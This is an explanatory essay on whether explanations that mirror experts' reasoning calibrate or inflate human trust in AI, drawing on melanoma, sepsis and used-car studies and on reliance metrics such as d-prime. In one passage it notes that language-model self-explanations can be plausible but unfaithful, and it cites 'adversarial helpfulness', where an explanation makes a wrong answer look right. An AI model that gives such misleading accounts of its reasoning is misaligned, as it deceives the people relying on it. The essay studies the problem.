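# Expert-congruent explanations: do they calibrate trust in AI or inflate it?

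## What an expert-congruent explanation is

An expert-congruent explanation explains an AI system's output by citing the reasons that the user, or experts in the user's field, would give for the same output. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, which is research on making the outputs of complex models understandable to their users. Supporters hope that people who recognise the reasons will follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, while critics suspect that people will simply follow it more.

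*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into melanomas and ordinary moles. Fourteen dermatologists first went through 3,611 images, choosing the signs that supported each diagnosis from a fixed list and outlining them on the lesion. The system learned to detect those signs. When it detects at least two melanoma signs, it outputs "melanoma", and the doctor sees a list of the detected signs with outlines drawn on the image. The list might say that the lesion has grey patterns and black dots at its edge, which is roughly what a colleague would point to.

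The explanation gives the doctor some evidence about whether the diagnosis is right, but less than it seems to. She now knows where to look, and if there are no black dots at the edge, she has a reason to doubt the output. But the rule that produces the diagnosis guarantees that every melanoma call, including the false ones, comes with at least two melanoma signs. Errors are not rare, since the system's balanced accuracy on test images (the average of its success rates on melanomas and on moles) was 81%. Even if she finds the signs on the skin, the diagnosis may be wrong, because some moles imitate melanomas. The dermatologists' list has an entry for these, "melanoma simulator". Since good and bad melanoma calls both come with a respectable list of reasons, the doctor can only learn whether a call is right by comparing the list with the lesion.

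### The basic terms

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, Miller (2018) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. For example, a system asked why it labeled a picture "spider" might answer that the animal has eight legs. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it was made. Having eight legs would be a good justification for the label even if the system had actually based it on a web in the background.

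That gap is why there are two words for the quality of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Later work still cites the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what led the model to its output. A dermatologist finds "grey patterns" a plausible reason for a melanoma diagnosis, but it is faithful only if grey patterns made the model more likely to give that diagnosis.

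Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They warn against asking users to judge it, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. One test scrambles the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and checks whether the explanations change. If they don't, the method explains nothing about the model, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. The tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

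Trust is a person's belief that the AI's output is dependable, and a doctor who rates her trust at eight out of ten is reporting that belief. Reliance is acting on the output, for instance by booking the biopsy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between psychological confidence and practical dependence. The two can differ, since a doctor who has little trust in the system may still follow it at the end of a long shift. This matters for reading the evidence because self-reported trust doesn't show whether people acted on the output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust, 41 of them by self-report.

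Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, such as removing a harmless mole because the system classified it as a melanoma. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, such as sending a patient home despite a correct melanoma classification. Discrimination is how much more often people follow correct outputs than incorrect ones.

Suppose a system makes 100 diagnoses, 80 right and 20 wrong. A doctor follows 64 of the right ones (80%) and 8 of the wrong ones (40%), so her discrimination is 40 percentage points. The developers then add explanations.

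- If she then follows 90% of the right diagnoses and 20% of the wrong ones, her discrimination has grown to 70 points. Her trust has moved towards calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the AI's actual correctness.
- If she follows 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, both rates have gone up by ten points and her discrimination is still 40. This is inflated trust: it has risen for correct and incorrect outputs alike.

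In the inflated case, the doctor makes 82 correct decisions out of 100, up from 76, because the system is right more often than not. A gain in accuracy can therefore hide the fact that she has become no better at spotting errors.

### The forms an explanation takes

The studies use three main forms of explanation. A saliency map is an image overlay marking the regions that most influenced a model's output, and the equivalent for text is a set of highlighted words. It shows where the model was sensitive, but the user has to infer why. If a map highlights the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist may find a sign of melanoma there and assume that the system used it, when the system may have reacted to something else in the same area. Chanda and colleagues call this problem the interpretability gap.

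A feature-based explanation lists the inputs that counted for or against an output, with their weights. For a hiring tool, it might show that a doctorate counted heavily in one applicant's favour and an online course certificate in another's.

Written reasons are sentences, such as the list of signs in the melanoma system. Large language models write reasons for their own answers, which researchers call self-explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training makes these models' explanations plausible by default, without similarly pushing them to be faithful.

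The form of an explanation can greatly affect how much people rely on the AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared highlights, bar charts and written text in cases where the AI's suggestion differed from the participant's first choice. Participants with no experience of AI who read written explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. For participants with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

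No form of explanation is inherently expert-congruent. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) found that popular feature-based methods align poorly with what experts consider important. Chanda and colleagues' system gave dermatologist-like reasons because they trained it to.

### Three kinds of match

When someone remarks that an explanation "matches" the user, they may mean any of three things.

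A system's output can match the answer the user expected, as when a doctor suspects melanoma and the system outputs melanoma. This match doesn't involve the explanation, though a user who likes the answer may well think better of the explanation. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) describes how this can distort experiments. Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict a model's output. If the model happens to answer as people expect, the task becomes easier, and researchers may wrongly credit the explanation method for people's correct predictions.

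In one sense, an expert-congruent explanation cites what the particular user would have cited. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that, while checking machine-made saliency maps before the study, the researchers noticed they judged a map to be good when it marked the words they would have marked. The paper calls this habit explanation confirmation bias.

An explanation can be expert-congruent in the sense that it gives reasons accepted in the field. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) call this expert alignment in *T-FIX*. In their example, two models both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not prioritise. The other cites, as a clinician would, a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on a standard set of criteria for body-wide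 inflammation. Across seven tasks and six leading language models available in January 2026, they found no consistent association between expert alignment and accuracy.

The definition of an expert-congruent explanation covers the user's own reasons and the field's reasons for the same output, whether or not the user expected that output. A doctor who thinks a lesion is a mole can still recognise the reasons she would give if she thought it was a melanoma. In such cases, a congruent explanation might change her mind, for better or worse.

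Users' reasons often differ from experts' reasons. A lay person asked why a patient might have sepsis might well say that he looks distressed. An explanation that gave this reason would match the lay person's thinking, but clinicians would mark it down. Technical language can also convince lay readers when the explanation doesn't match their own reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of terminology that convinces a non-expert, while a doctor recognises that its reasoning is flawed.

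Experts can be mistaken too. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a hypothetical decision-maker who believes that a doctorate leads to good performance at work. She sees two recommended candidates, one with an explanation that cites a doctorate and the other with an explanation that cites an online certificate. She hires the first candidate with more confidence because the explanation fits her belief. If that belief is wrong, the explanation has reinforced her error, and recognising her own reasoning in it would not alert her.

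Experts in the same field also explain cases differently. In the melanoma study, when two clinicians explained the same image, the signs they chose had an average overlap of only 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no shared signs) to 1 (identical lists). Some of those pairs presumably disagreed about the diagnosis too, but an explanation in one dermatologist's terms may still seem fairly unfamiliar to another.

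### Plausible and faithful are separate questions

An explanation can have either quality without the other.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The melanoma system derives its diagnosis from the grey patterns and black dots it has detected, and lists them. | A heat map over a text marks random meaningful words as decisive. |
| **Implausible** | A saliency map correctly shows that a model reacted to a ruler lying beside the lesion. | A heat map over a text marks random punctuation marks as decisive. |

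Both unfaithful examples come from a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights never reflect how the model works, but users still do better with them because the more plausible highlights accompany the correct answers. Calibrating trust therefore depends on whether plausibility goes together with correctness. An unfaithful explanation could in principle meet that condition, but only by luck or special design. With a faithful explanation, there is at least a reason to expect the connection, because the explanation shows the ruler when a ruler misleads the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

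Rulers and surgical skin marks are known false cues in dermatology, so an implausible explanation that exposes them helps the doctor. But implausible explanations can also cite valid cues. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of fakery. This seemingly absurd cue is valid because the fake reviews in the dataset were all about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. A user who rejects every unfamiliar reason would reject correct answers here. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls grading explanations by their fit with human knowledge the "pitfall of plausibility", since a model may work in ways no human would.

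Even the explanation in the top left cell may not be completely faithful. The melanoma system's list is faithful to the last step, from signs to diagnosis, but its detector for grey patterns may also respond to other things. This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### Familiar reasons as a check, or as reassurance

Chanda and colleagues argue that familiar reasons are valuable because users can verify them. They acknowledge that a system steered towards the signs humans use may miss patterns humans do not see, but they think this is an acceptable trade-off where safety is at stake.

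Chen and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this view. Most explanation methods derive the explanation from the model alone, so once the user has the case and the model's prediction, the explanation adds no information about the true answer. Anything more has to come from the user's own knowledge, which she can use to judge whether an input should count at all and whether it points in the direction the model assumes. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. Highlighting "basketball" can teach the alien that the model links this string to sports, but the alien cannot tell whether the model is right. A doctor is in much the same position when the reasons she is given lie outside her knowledge. There is also some evidence from practice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists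 reached a balanced accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher with dermatologist-like explanations than with a plain AI, although the earlier reader study by Chanda and colleagues had found higher trust and no significant gain in accuracy.

The opposing view is that familiar reasons reassure people whether or not the answer is right. Miller reports that people more readily accept explanations consistent with their prior beliefs. He adds that while the user wants to understand a decision, whoever supplies the explanation may want her trust, and a less likely but more convincing explanation can be better at gaining it. In *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw visual explanations tended to believe that a model's predictions were correct even when they were wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite similar findings for self-explanations, including what one group calls "adversarial helpfulness", where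 an explanation makes a wrong answer look right. However, these results concern explanations in general and do not isolate the effect of familiarity.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues come closer, and they offer evidence for both sides. Participants agreed with the model more often when its explanation fitted their intuitions, as the critics would predict. But they also agreed more often when the experimenters disguised the task so that participants couldn't use their intuitions, which suggests that knowledge gives people grounds to object. Healthcare research is similarly mixed. The review by Strong and colleagues included 53 studies that dealt with explanations or the communication of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22, including some of the same studies, showed that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or inducing over-reliance.

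Both views assume that the explanation's effect depends on the user's own knowledge. They disagree about what she does when the reasons look familiar. She may check them against the lesion, or she may take the list as a sign that the checking has been done. Checking helps only if wrong answers tend to come with reasons that fail inspection. If the AI wrongly diagnoses melanoma and cites grey patterns and black dots that really are on the skin, checking for them won't reveal the error.

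## How match and reliance are measured

To find out whether a doctor checks an AI's familiar reasons or just takes comfort in them, researchers have to measure how closely those reasons match her own and what she does both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Some common measures can make reassurance look like calibrated trust.

### Counting shared reasons

Chanda and colleagues measured match with the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, the same 0-to-1 score that gave an average overlap of 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. Their clinicians and their AI chose from the same fixed list of signs, so the calculation only requires counting:

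overlap = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP ("true positives") is the number of signs that both the clinician and the AI cited, FP ("false positives") the number that only the AI cited, and FN ("false negatives") the number that only the clinician cited. Suppose a dermatologist cites grey patterns, black dots at the edge and thick lines, while the AI cites grey patterns and a white area. Then TP is 1, FP is 1 and FN is 2, so the overlap is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. If the AI had also cited the black dots, the overlap would be 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67.

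The formula gives the same result if the two lists swap places, so it does not treat the clinician's list as the correct one, even though the labels suggest it does. A high score means only that both cited the same things, and both may be wrong. The score also gives every sign equal weight and needs a common vocabulary. If people explain themselves in free text, someone has to decide whether "uneven colour" and "grey patterns" are the same reason. Scores near 1 are not a realistic target. The melanoma system's average overlap with clinicians was 0.27, about the same as the clinicians' overlap with each other.

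Researchers need to collect the user's reasons before she sees the AI's. If they ask afterwards, she may repeat what she has just read, and the overlap will partly measure the AI's influence on her. Chanda and colleagues therefore ran their study in three phases. Clinicians first diagnosed 15 images without AI and picked the signs that supported each diagnosis. At least two weeks later they saw the same images with the AI's diagnosis, and after at least two more weeks they saw them with the diagnosis and its reasons. Nobody told them the images were the same. But a clinician's list could be months old by the time the researchers compared her trust with it, and she might not have given quite the same reasons again.

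### Shared reasons and shared answers

People tend to trust an AI that agrees with them, whatever its reasons. In the melanoma study, clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 out of 10 when their diagnosis agreed with the AI's and at 4.8 when it did not. This makes the effect of shared reasons hard to isolate, because people who share the AI's answer usually share its reasons too. On the study's list, almost every sign of a mole implies that there are no distinct signs of melanoma, so a doctor who diagnosed a mole will share few reasons with a system that listed two signs of melanoma. If researchers pooled all the images, overlap in reasons would probably predict trust even if nobody had read the AI's reasons.

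Chanda and colleagues dealt with this by correlating trust with overlap only on images where the clinician and the AI gave the same diagnosis. They also repeated the calculation with trust ratings from the second phase, when the clinicians had not yet seen any reasons. That correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, whereas the correlation was slightly positive once the clinicians could see the reasons. This counts against the possibility that clear-cut lesions produced both similar lists and high trust, because those lesions should have attracted high trust in the second phase too.

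A more direct method is to vary the answer and the reasons independently, as Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) did with everyday moral dilemmas in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. For each of eight dilemmas, the researchers prepared replies that paired each possible decision with each of two competing values. In the paper's opening example, an advisor can recommend turning down a promotion because children need a parent who is present, or because doing so leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. Each participant met three AI advisors. One matched both the decision and the reasons favoured by the participant's values, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons.

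When asked which advisor they would consult, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision and eight points more often than the one that shared both. The preference was weaker when they considered using the same advisors for new tasks. Shared reasons can therefore attract people even when the advisor reaches the opposite decision, which a study could not show if advisors with the same reasons always reached the same decision. The design can isolate the effect of shared reasons, but these dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and participants chose among advisors without having to act on any advice. Measuring calibration requires a task in which the AI can be wrong.

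### Following rates and relative reliance

For such a task, the simplest approach is to calculate how often people's final answer agrees with the AI's, separately for correct and incorrect outputs. The rate of agreement with incorrect outputs measures over-reliance, and the rate of disagreement with correct outputs measures under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which took this approach.

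Following rates are flawed because they include coincidental agreement. A doctor who would have diagnosed melanoma anyway counts as following an AI that gives the same diagnosis, even if she never saw its answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. The researcher asks for an answer before showing the AI's, lets the person revise it, and then looks only at the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

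- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which her first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her answer.

Both would be 100% for someone who always knew whom to believe. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, calculated them for 223 dermatologists who had 15 years of experience on average. Each judged 24 sets of lesion images on a sliding scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating on the same kind of scale and could move the slider. The AI gave no reasons, and the researchers had arranged for it to be wrong on five of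 the 24. These were the results:

| First answer | AI | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

The doctors had 1,384 opportunities to let the AI correct them (139 + 1,245) and took 139, so their relative AI reliance was 10.04%. They had 569 opportunities to reject wrong advice from the AI (487 + 82) and took 487, so their relative self-reliance was 85.6%.

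Measuring the same doctors by following rates would give a very different result. When the AI was wrong, their final answer was also wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. In 543 of those 625 cases, the doctor had already been wrong before she saw the AI's rating, so the 56% makes over-reliance look much more severe than it was. These doctors mostly kept their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while the AI's was 79%.

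The doctors do not seem to have been selective about the few answers they changed. In the table, they gave up a right answer in 14.4% of the cases where the AI was wrong and adopted a right one in only 10.0% of the cases where it could have corrected them. However, Küper and colleagues counted any slider position near the middle as wrong, so a doctor who correctly rated a melanoma at 65 and then slid to 58 appears in the table as misled, although she had only become less sure. The study also measured what fraction of the distance to the AI's rating the doctors moved. This fraction was slightly larger for correct advice than for incorrect advice, so the doctors could tell good advice from bad at best weakly.

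Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each mean little without the other. A doctor who never changes her mind scores 100% on relative self-reliance and 0% on relative AI reliance, and one who always defers to the AI has the opposite scores. An intervention can raise one measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all.

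The relative measures also have drawbacks. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, so the measures leave these cases out. In the dermatologist study, the doctor and the AI were both right or both wrong in nearly two thirds of the decisions. The omitted cases can matter a great deal, because a doctor who shares the AI's mistake and then reads reasons she agrees with may lose whatever doubts she had. Neither relative measure would register this change. Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour, since people who have committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it than people who see the AI's answer along with the case. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for one.

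The reasons a doctor writes down beforehand support her own diagnosis, so comparing them with the AI's reasons makes sense only where the two diagnoses agree. Relative reliance is informative only where they disagree, so a study of familiar explanations that combined the two methods unchanged would have no cases in which it could use both. Researchers could instead ask each doctor in advance what she would cite for either diagnosis, or they could construct familiar and unfamiliar explanations for the same output and assign them at random.

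### Discrimination as a single number

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to recognise correct outputs from the readiness to follow outputs in general. In this model, each AI output seems more or less believable to the user, and correct outputs seem somewhat more believable on average than incorrect ones. She follows every output whose believability exceeds some threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she follows more correct outputs and more incorrect ones. She becomes better at telling them apart only if the gap in average believability between correct and incorrect outputs widens.

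The measure of that gap is d-prime, written d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs she follows, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect outputs she follows. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell signal from noise, according to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), and larger values mean she can tell them apart more easily.

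d′ refines the simple subtraction that defines discrimination. Following 50% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones gives a d′ of 0.25, while following 95% and 85% gives 0.61. Both differences are ten points, but a ten-point difference near the top of the scale requires a larger gap in believability. d′ can't be calculated when someone follows every output or none, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so someone who followed 12 correct outputs out of 12 would get a rate of 12.5 / 13, or 96%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction in a study of whether people could recognise AI teammates.

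The measure for the threshold is c, the average of z(H) and z(F) with the sign reversed. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting the AI's output, and a positive c means leaning towards rejecting it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including some from the melanoma study. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% if it was incorrect. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. So people could partly tell good advice from bad, but they rejected most of both, even though the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

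*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also makes this distinction. It compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, and separates the performance they lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the performance they lose by failing to distinguish when they should follow it. Reducing the first loss may not reduce the second. For example, telling people to accept more advice from an accurate AI could improve their results without making them better at spotting its errors.

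### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Researchers can't replace these measures by simply asking people how much they trust each output. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) recorded both stated trust and behaviour. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was correct only after answering.

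After adjustment for other factors, the clinicians rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than correct ones, so they noticed some difference. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16.47% of the correct ones, although that figure includes some decisions they failed to record within a 45-second limit. Excluding those decisions, they rejected 13.15% of correct recommendations and accepted 51.66% of wrong ones.

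The clinicians' behaviour did discriminate between correct and wrong recommendations. They accepted about 84% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of nearly 1. But nobody could have worked out the 50% from the trust ratings. One possible reason is that a clinician may find a recommendation less convincing than usual but still above their threshold for accepting it. The averages cannot show how often that happened, because the clinicians who gave low ratings to wrong advice may not be the ones who accepted it.

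Other studies also find only a loose connection between what people report and how much they rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. In a 380-person experiment in *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), explanations made participants rely more on the AI for some pricing decisions but did not change their trust ratings.

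Among the dermatologists, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in reliance. Those who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they accepted more of its corrections but also more of its mistakes. This is what one would expect if trust makes people readier to accept the AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A rise in trust alone therefore does not show that trust is better calibrated.

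### A worked example

Accuracy can mislead in much the same way, as an experiment on used cars shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. Participants received advice from an AI that was correct on 75% of the listings. The researchers assigned 60 people to each of four interfaces. The first showed only the AI's overall verdict. The second added one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical data. The third showed the overall verdict with a written explanation. The fourth showed all three verdicts with a written explanation for them.

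From the plainest interface to the richest, the rate at which people followed correct verdicts rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. The rate at which they overrode wrong verdicts fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, which means that they followed 56.2% of wrong verdicts with the plainest interface and 64.6% with the richest. The values of d′ are:

- plainest: z(0.678) − z(0.562) = 0.462 − 0.156 = 0.306, or about 0.31
- richest: z(0.774) − z(0.646) = 0.752 − 0.375 = 0.377, or about 0.38

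The change of 0.07 is too small to count as an improvement. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the standard error of the change is about 0.14, twice the change itself, even if all the decisions are treated as independent. The threshold c moved much further, from −0.31 to −0.56. Mishra and colleagues reached the same conclusion by plotting the two rates against each other. The four interfaces differed almost exactly as they would if people had agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

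Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right, nevertheless improved. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then:

joint accuracy = p × (rate of following correct verdicts) + (1 − p) × (rate of overriding wrong verdicts)

With p at 0.75, this gives 61.8% for the plainest interface and 66.9% for the richest. A developer could truthfully report that the richest interface made people about five percentage points more accurate, but the gain exists only because the AI was usually right. Someone who ignored the listings and copied the AI every time would have scored 75%.

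Suppose the AI gets worse but the two rates stay the same. The richer interface raises people's accuracy by 9.6 points on cases where the AI is right and lowers it by 8.4 points on cases where the AI is wrong. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, these effects cancel out when 9.6 × p = 8.4 × (1 − p), or p = 0.467. The richer interface therefore makes people less accurate overall if the AI is right less than about 47% of the time.

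| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Joint accuracy, plainest | Joint accuracy, richest |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 47% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

The rates would probably change soon if people could see the AI failing, but participants in this experiment got no feedback, and in many real settings feedback is slow. The reversal can matter even if the AI isn't bad overall, because an AI that is right 75% of the time on average may do much worse on some group of difficult cases. People who have learned to follow it more will then do worse on those cases, even while their average improves.

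The experiment also suggests that people took agreement between the verdicts from the photographs and the technical data as confirmation that the AI was right. Agreement carried no information about correctness, because the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether the two verdicts agreed or conflicted. On listings where they agreed, displaying them raised the rate of following correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate of overriding wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. On listings where they conflicted, displaying them changed almost nothing. Both verdicts came from the same underlying model, so they were hardly independent.

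Mishra and colleagues varied how rich the interface was, not how familiar the reasons were, so their results cannot show what an expert-congruent explanation does. A doctor might also treat agreement between the AI's reasons and her own as confirmation, though. The same test can be applied to studies of familiar explanations. An explanation calibrates trust only if the gap between how often people follow correct outputs and how often they follow incorrect ones widens, or d′ rises, by more than chance would explain. If people follow the AI more often without either change, the explanation has inflated their trust.

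## How people draw conclusions from an explanation like their own

How often people follow the AI and their d′ can measure whether an explanation changed what they did, but not how they reasoned. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical account of that reasoning for saliency maps. In this theory, people start by assuming that the AI would give the same answer as they would. They then compare the AI's saliency map with the map they would have drawn for each possible answer, and shift their expectations towards answers whose maps look more like the AI's. The theory covers what people think the AI answered, not whether a familiar explanation gives them a reason to believe that answer.

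### Expecting the AI to see what you see

Belief projection is a person's assumption that an AI makes decisions the way they would. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) looked for it by showing participants photographs with two labels each and asking them to predict which label ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had chosen. One photograph showed a barn that the AI had mistaken for a flagpole.

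Someone who always recognised the object and assumed the AI did too would predict all of the AI's correct answers and none of its mistakes. Participants who saw no explanation tended towards this pattern, predicting 85% of the correct answers and 33% of the mistakes. They were worse at predicting mistakes when they knew the categories well, apparently because a person who can easily tell two breeds of terrier apart expects the AI to do so too.

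These results fit belief projection, but they would look much the same if participants thought the AI was accurate, because either belief would lead them to pick the label they think is true. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) offers evidence that doesn't depend on accuracy. Its participants predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose in decision problems, and on average they overestimated how similar its choices were to people's.

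### Comparing two maps

Yang, Folke and Shafto describe the next step with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a photograph x, the AI's saliency map e and a candidate answer c, it reads:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

- **P(c | x)**, the prior, is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI answered c before she has seen the map. Belief projection makes it high for the answer she would give herself.
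- **p(e | c, x)**, the likelihood, is how probable it is that she would have given the map e as her own explanation for the answer c.
- **P(c | e, x)**, the posterior, is how likely she thinks c is once she has seen the map.
- **Σ** adds up the same product for every candidate answer c′, including c, so that the posteriors sum to 1.

The likelihood depends on how closely the AI's map resembles hers:

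p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, eᴾ))]

Here eᴾ is the map she would draw for the answer c, sim is the similarity of the two maps, from 0 to 1, and exp is the exponential function. The likelihood is highest when the maps are identical and falls as they diverge. The positive number λ (lambda) sets how steeply it falls and is the theory's only adjustable number. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's readiness to generalise from one thing to another declines roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

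For sim, the theory uses cosine similarity:

sim(e, eᴾ) = Σ eᵢeᵢᴾ / (√Σeᵢ² × √Σ(eᵢᴾ)²)

Each map gives every pixel a value from 0 (least important) to 1 (most important), and i numbers the pixels. The top line multiplies the two maps' values for each pixel and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the overall size of both maps, so that a map doesn't score well just by highlighting a lot. The score ranges from 0, when the maps have no highlighted pixel in common, to 1, when they highlight the same pixels in the same proportions.

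Suppose the barn photograph had only three pixels, showing the weathervane, the roof and the wall. The AI's map gives them the values 1, 0.75 and 0. A person would mark only the weathervane (1, 0, 0) to justify "flagpole", but mostly the wall and some of the roof (0, 0.58, 1) to justify "barn". The formula gives a similarity of 0.8 for "flagpole" and 0.3 for "barn".

She can see that it is a barn, so she starts with a prior of 0.3 that the AI answered "flagpole" and 0.7 that it answered "barn". Take λ to be 5, a value chosen only for illustration. The λ in front of the exponential is the same for both answers and cancels out, which leaves:

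- flagpole: 0.3 × exp[−5 × (1 − 0.8)] = 0.3 × 0.368 = 0.110
- barn: 0.7 × exp[−5 × (1 − 0.3)] = 0.7 × 0.030 = 0.021

The posterior for "flagpole" is 0.110 / (0.110 + 0.021), or about 0.84. She now thinks the AI probably answered "flagpole", and she still knows it was shown a barn.

She changes her estimate because the two similarities differ. If the AI's map had scored 0.8 for both answers, she would have stayed at 0.3. An explanation can therefore look familiar without indicating which answer the AI gave, because it would look just as familiar for the other answer. For example, a dermatologist could not tell from a map covering the whole lesion whether the AI had answered "melanoma" or "mole".

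### Testing the theory

Yang, Folke and Shafto preregistered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. They used 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Each came with its true label and a false one. The false label was ResNet-50's answer if it had misclassified the photograph, and otherwise a category it tended to confuse with the true one.

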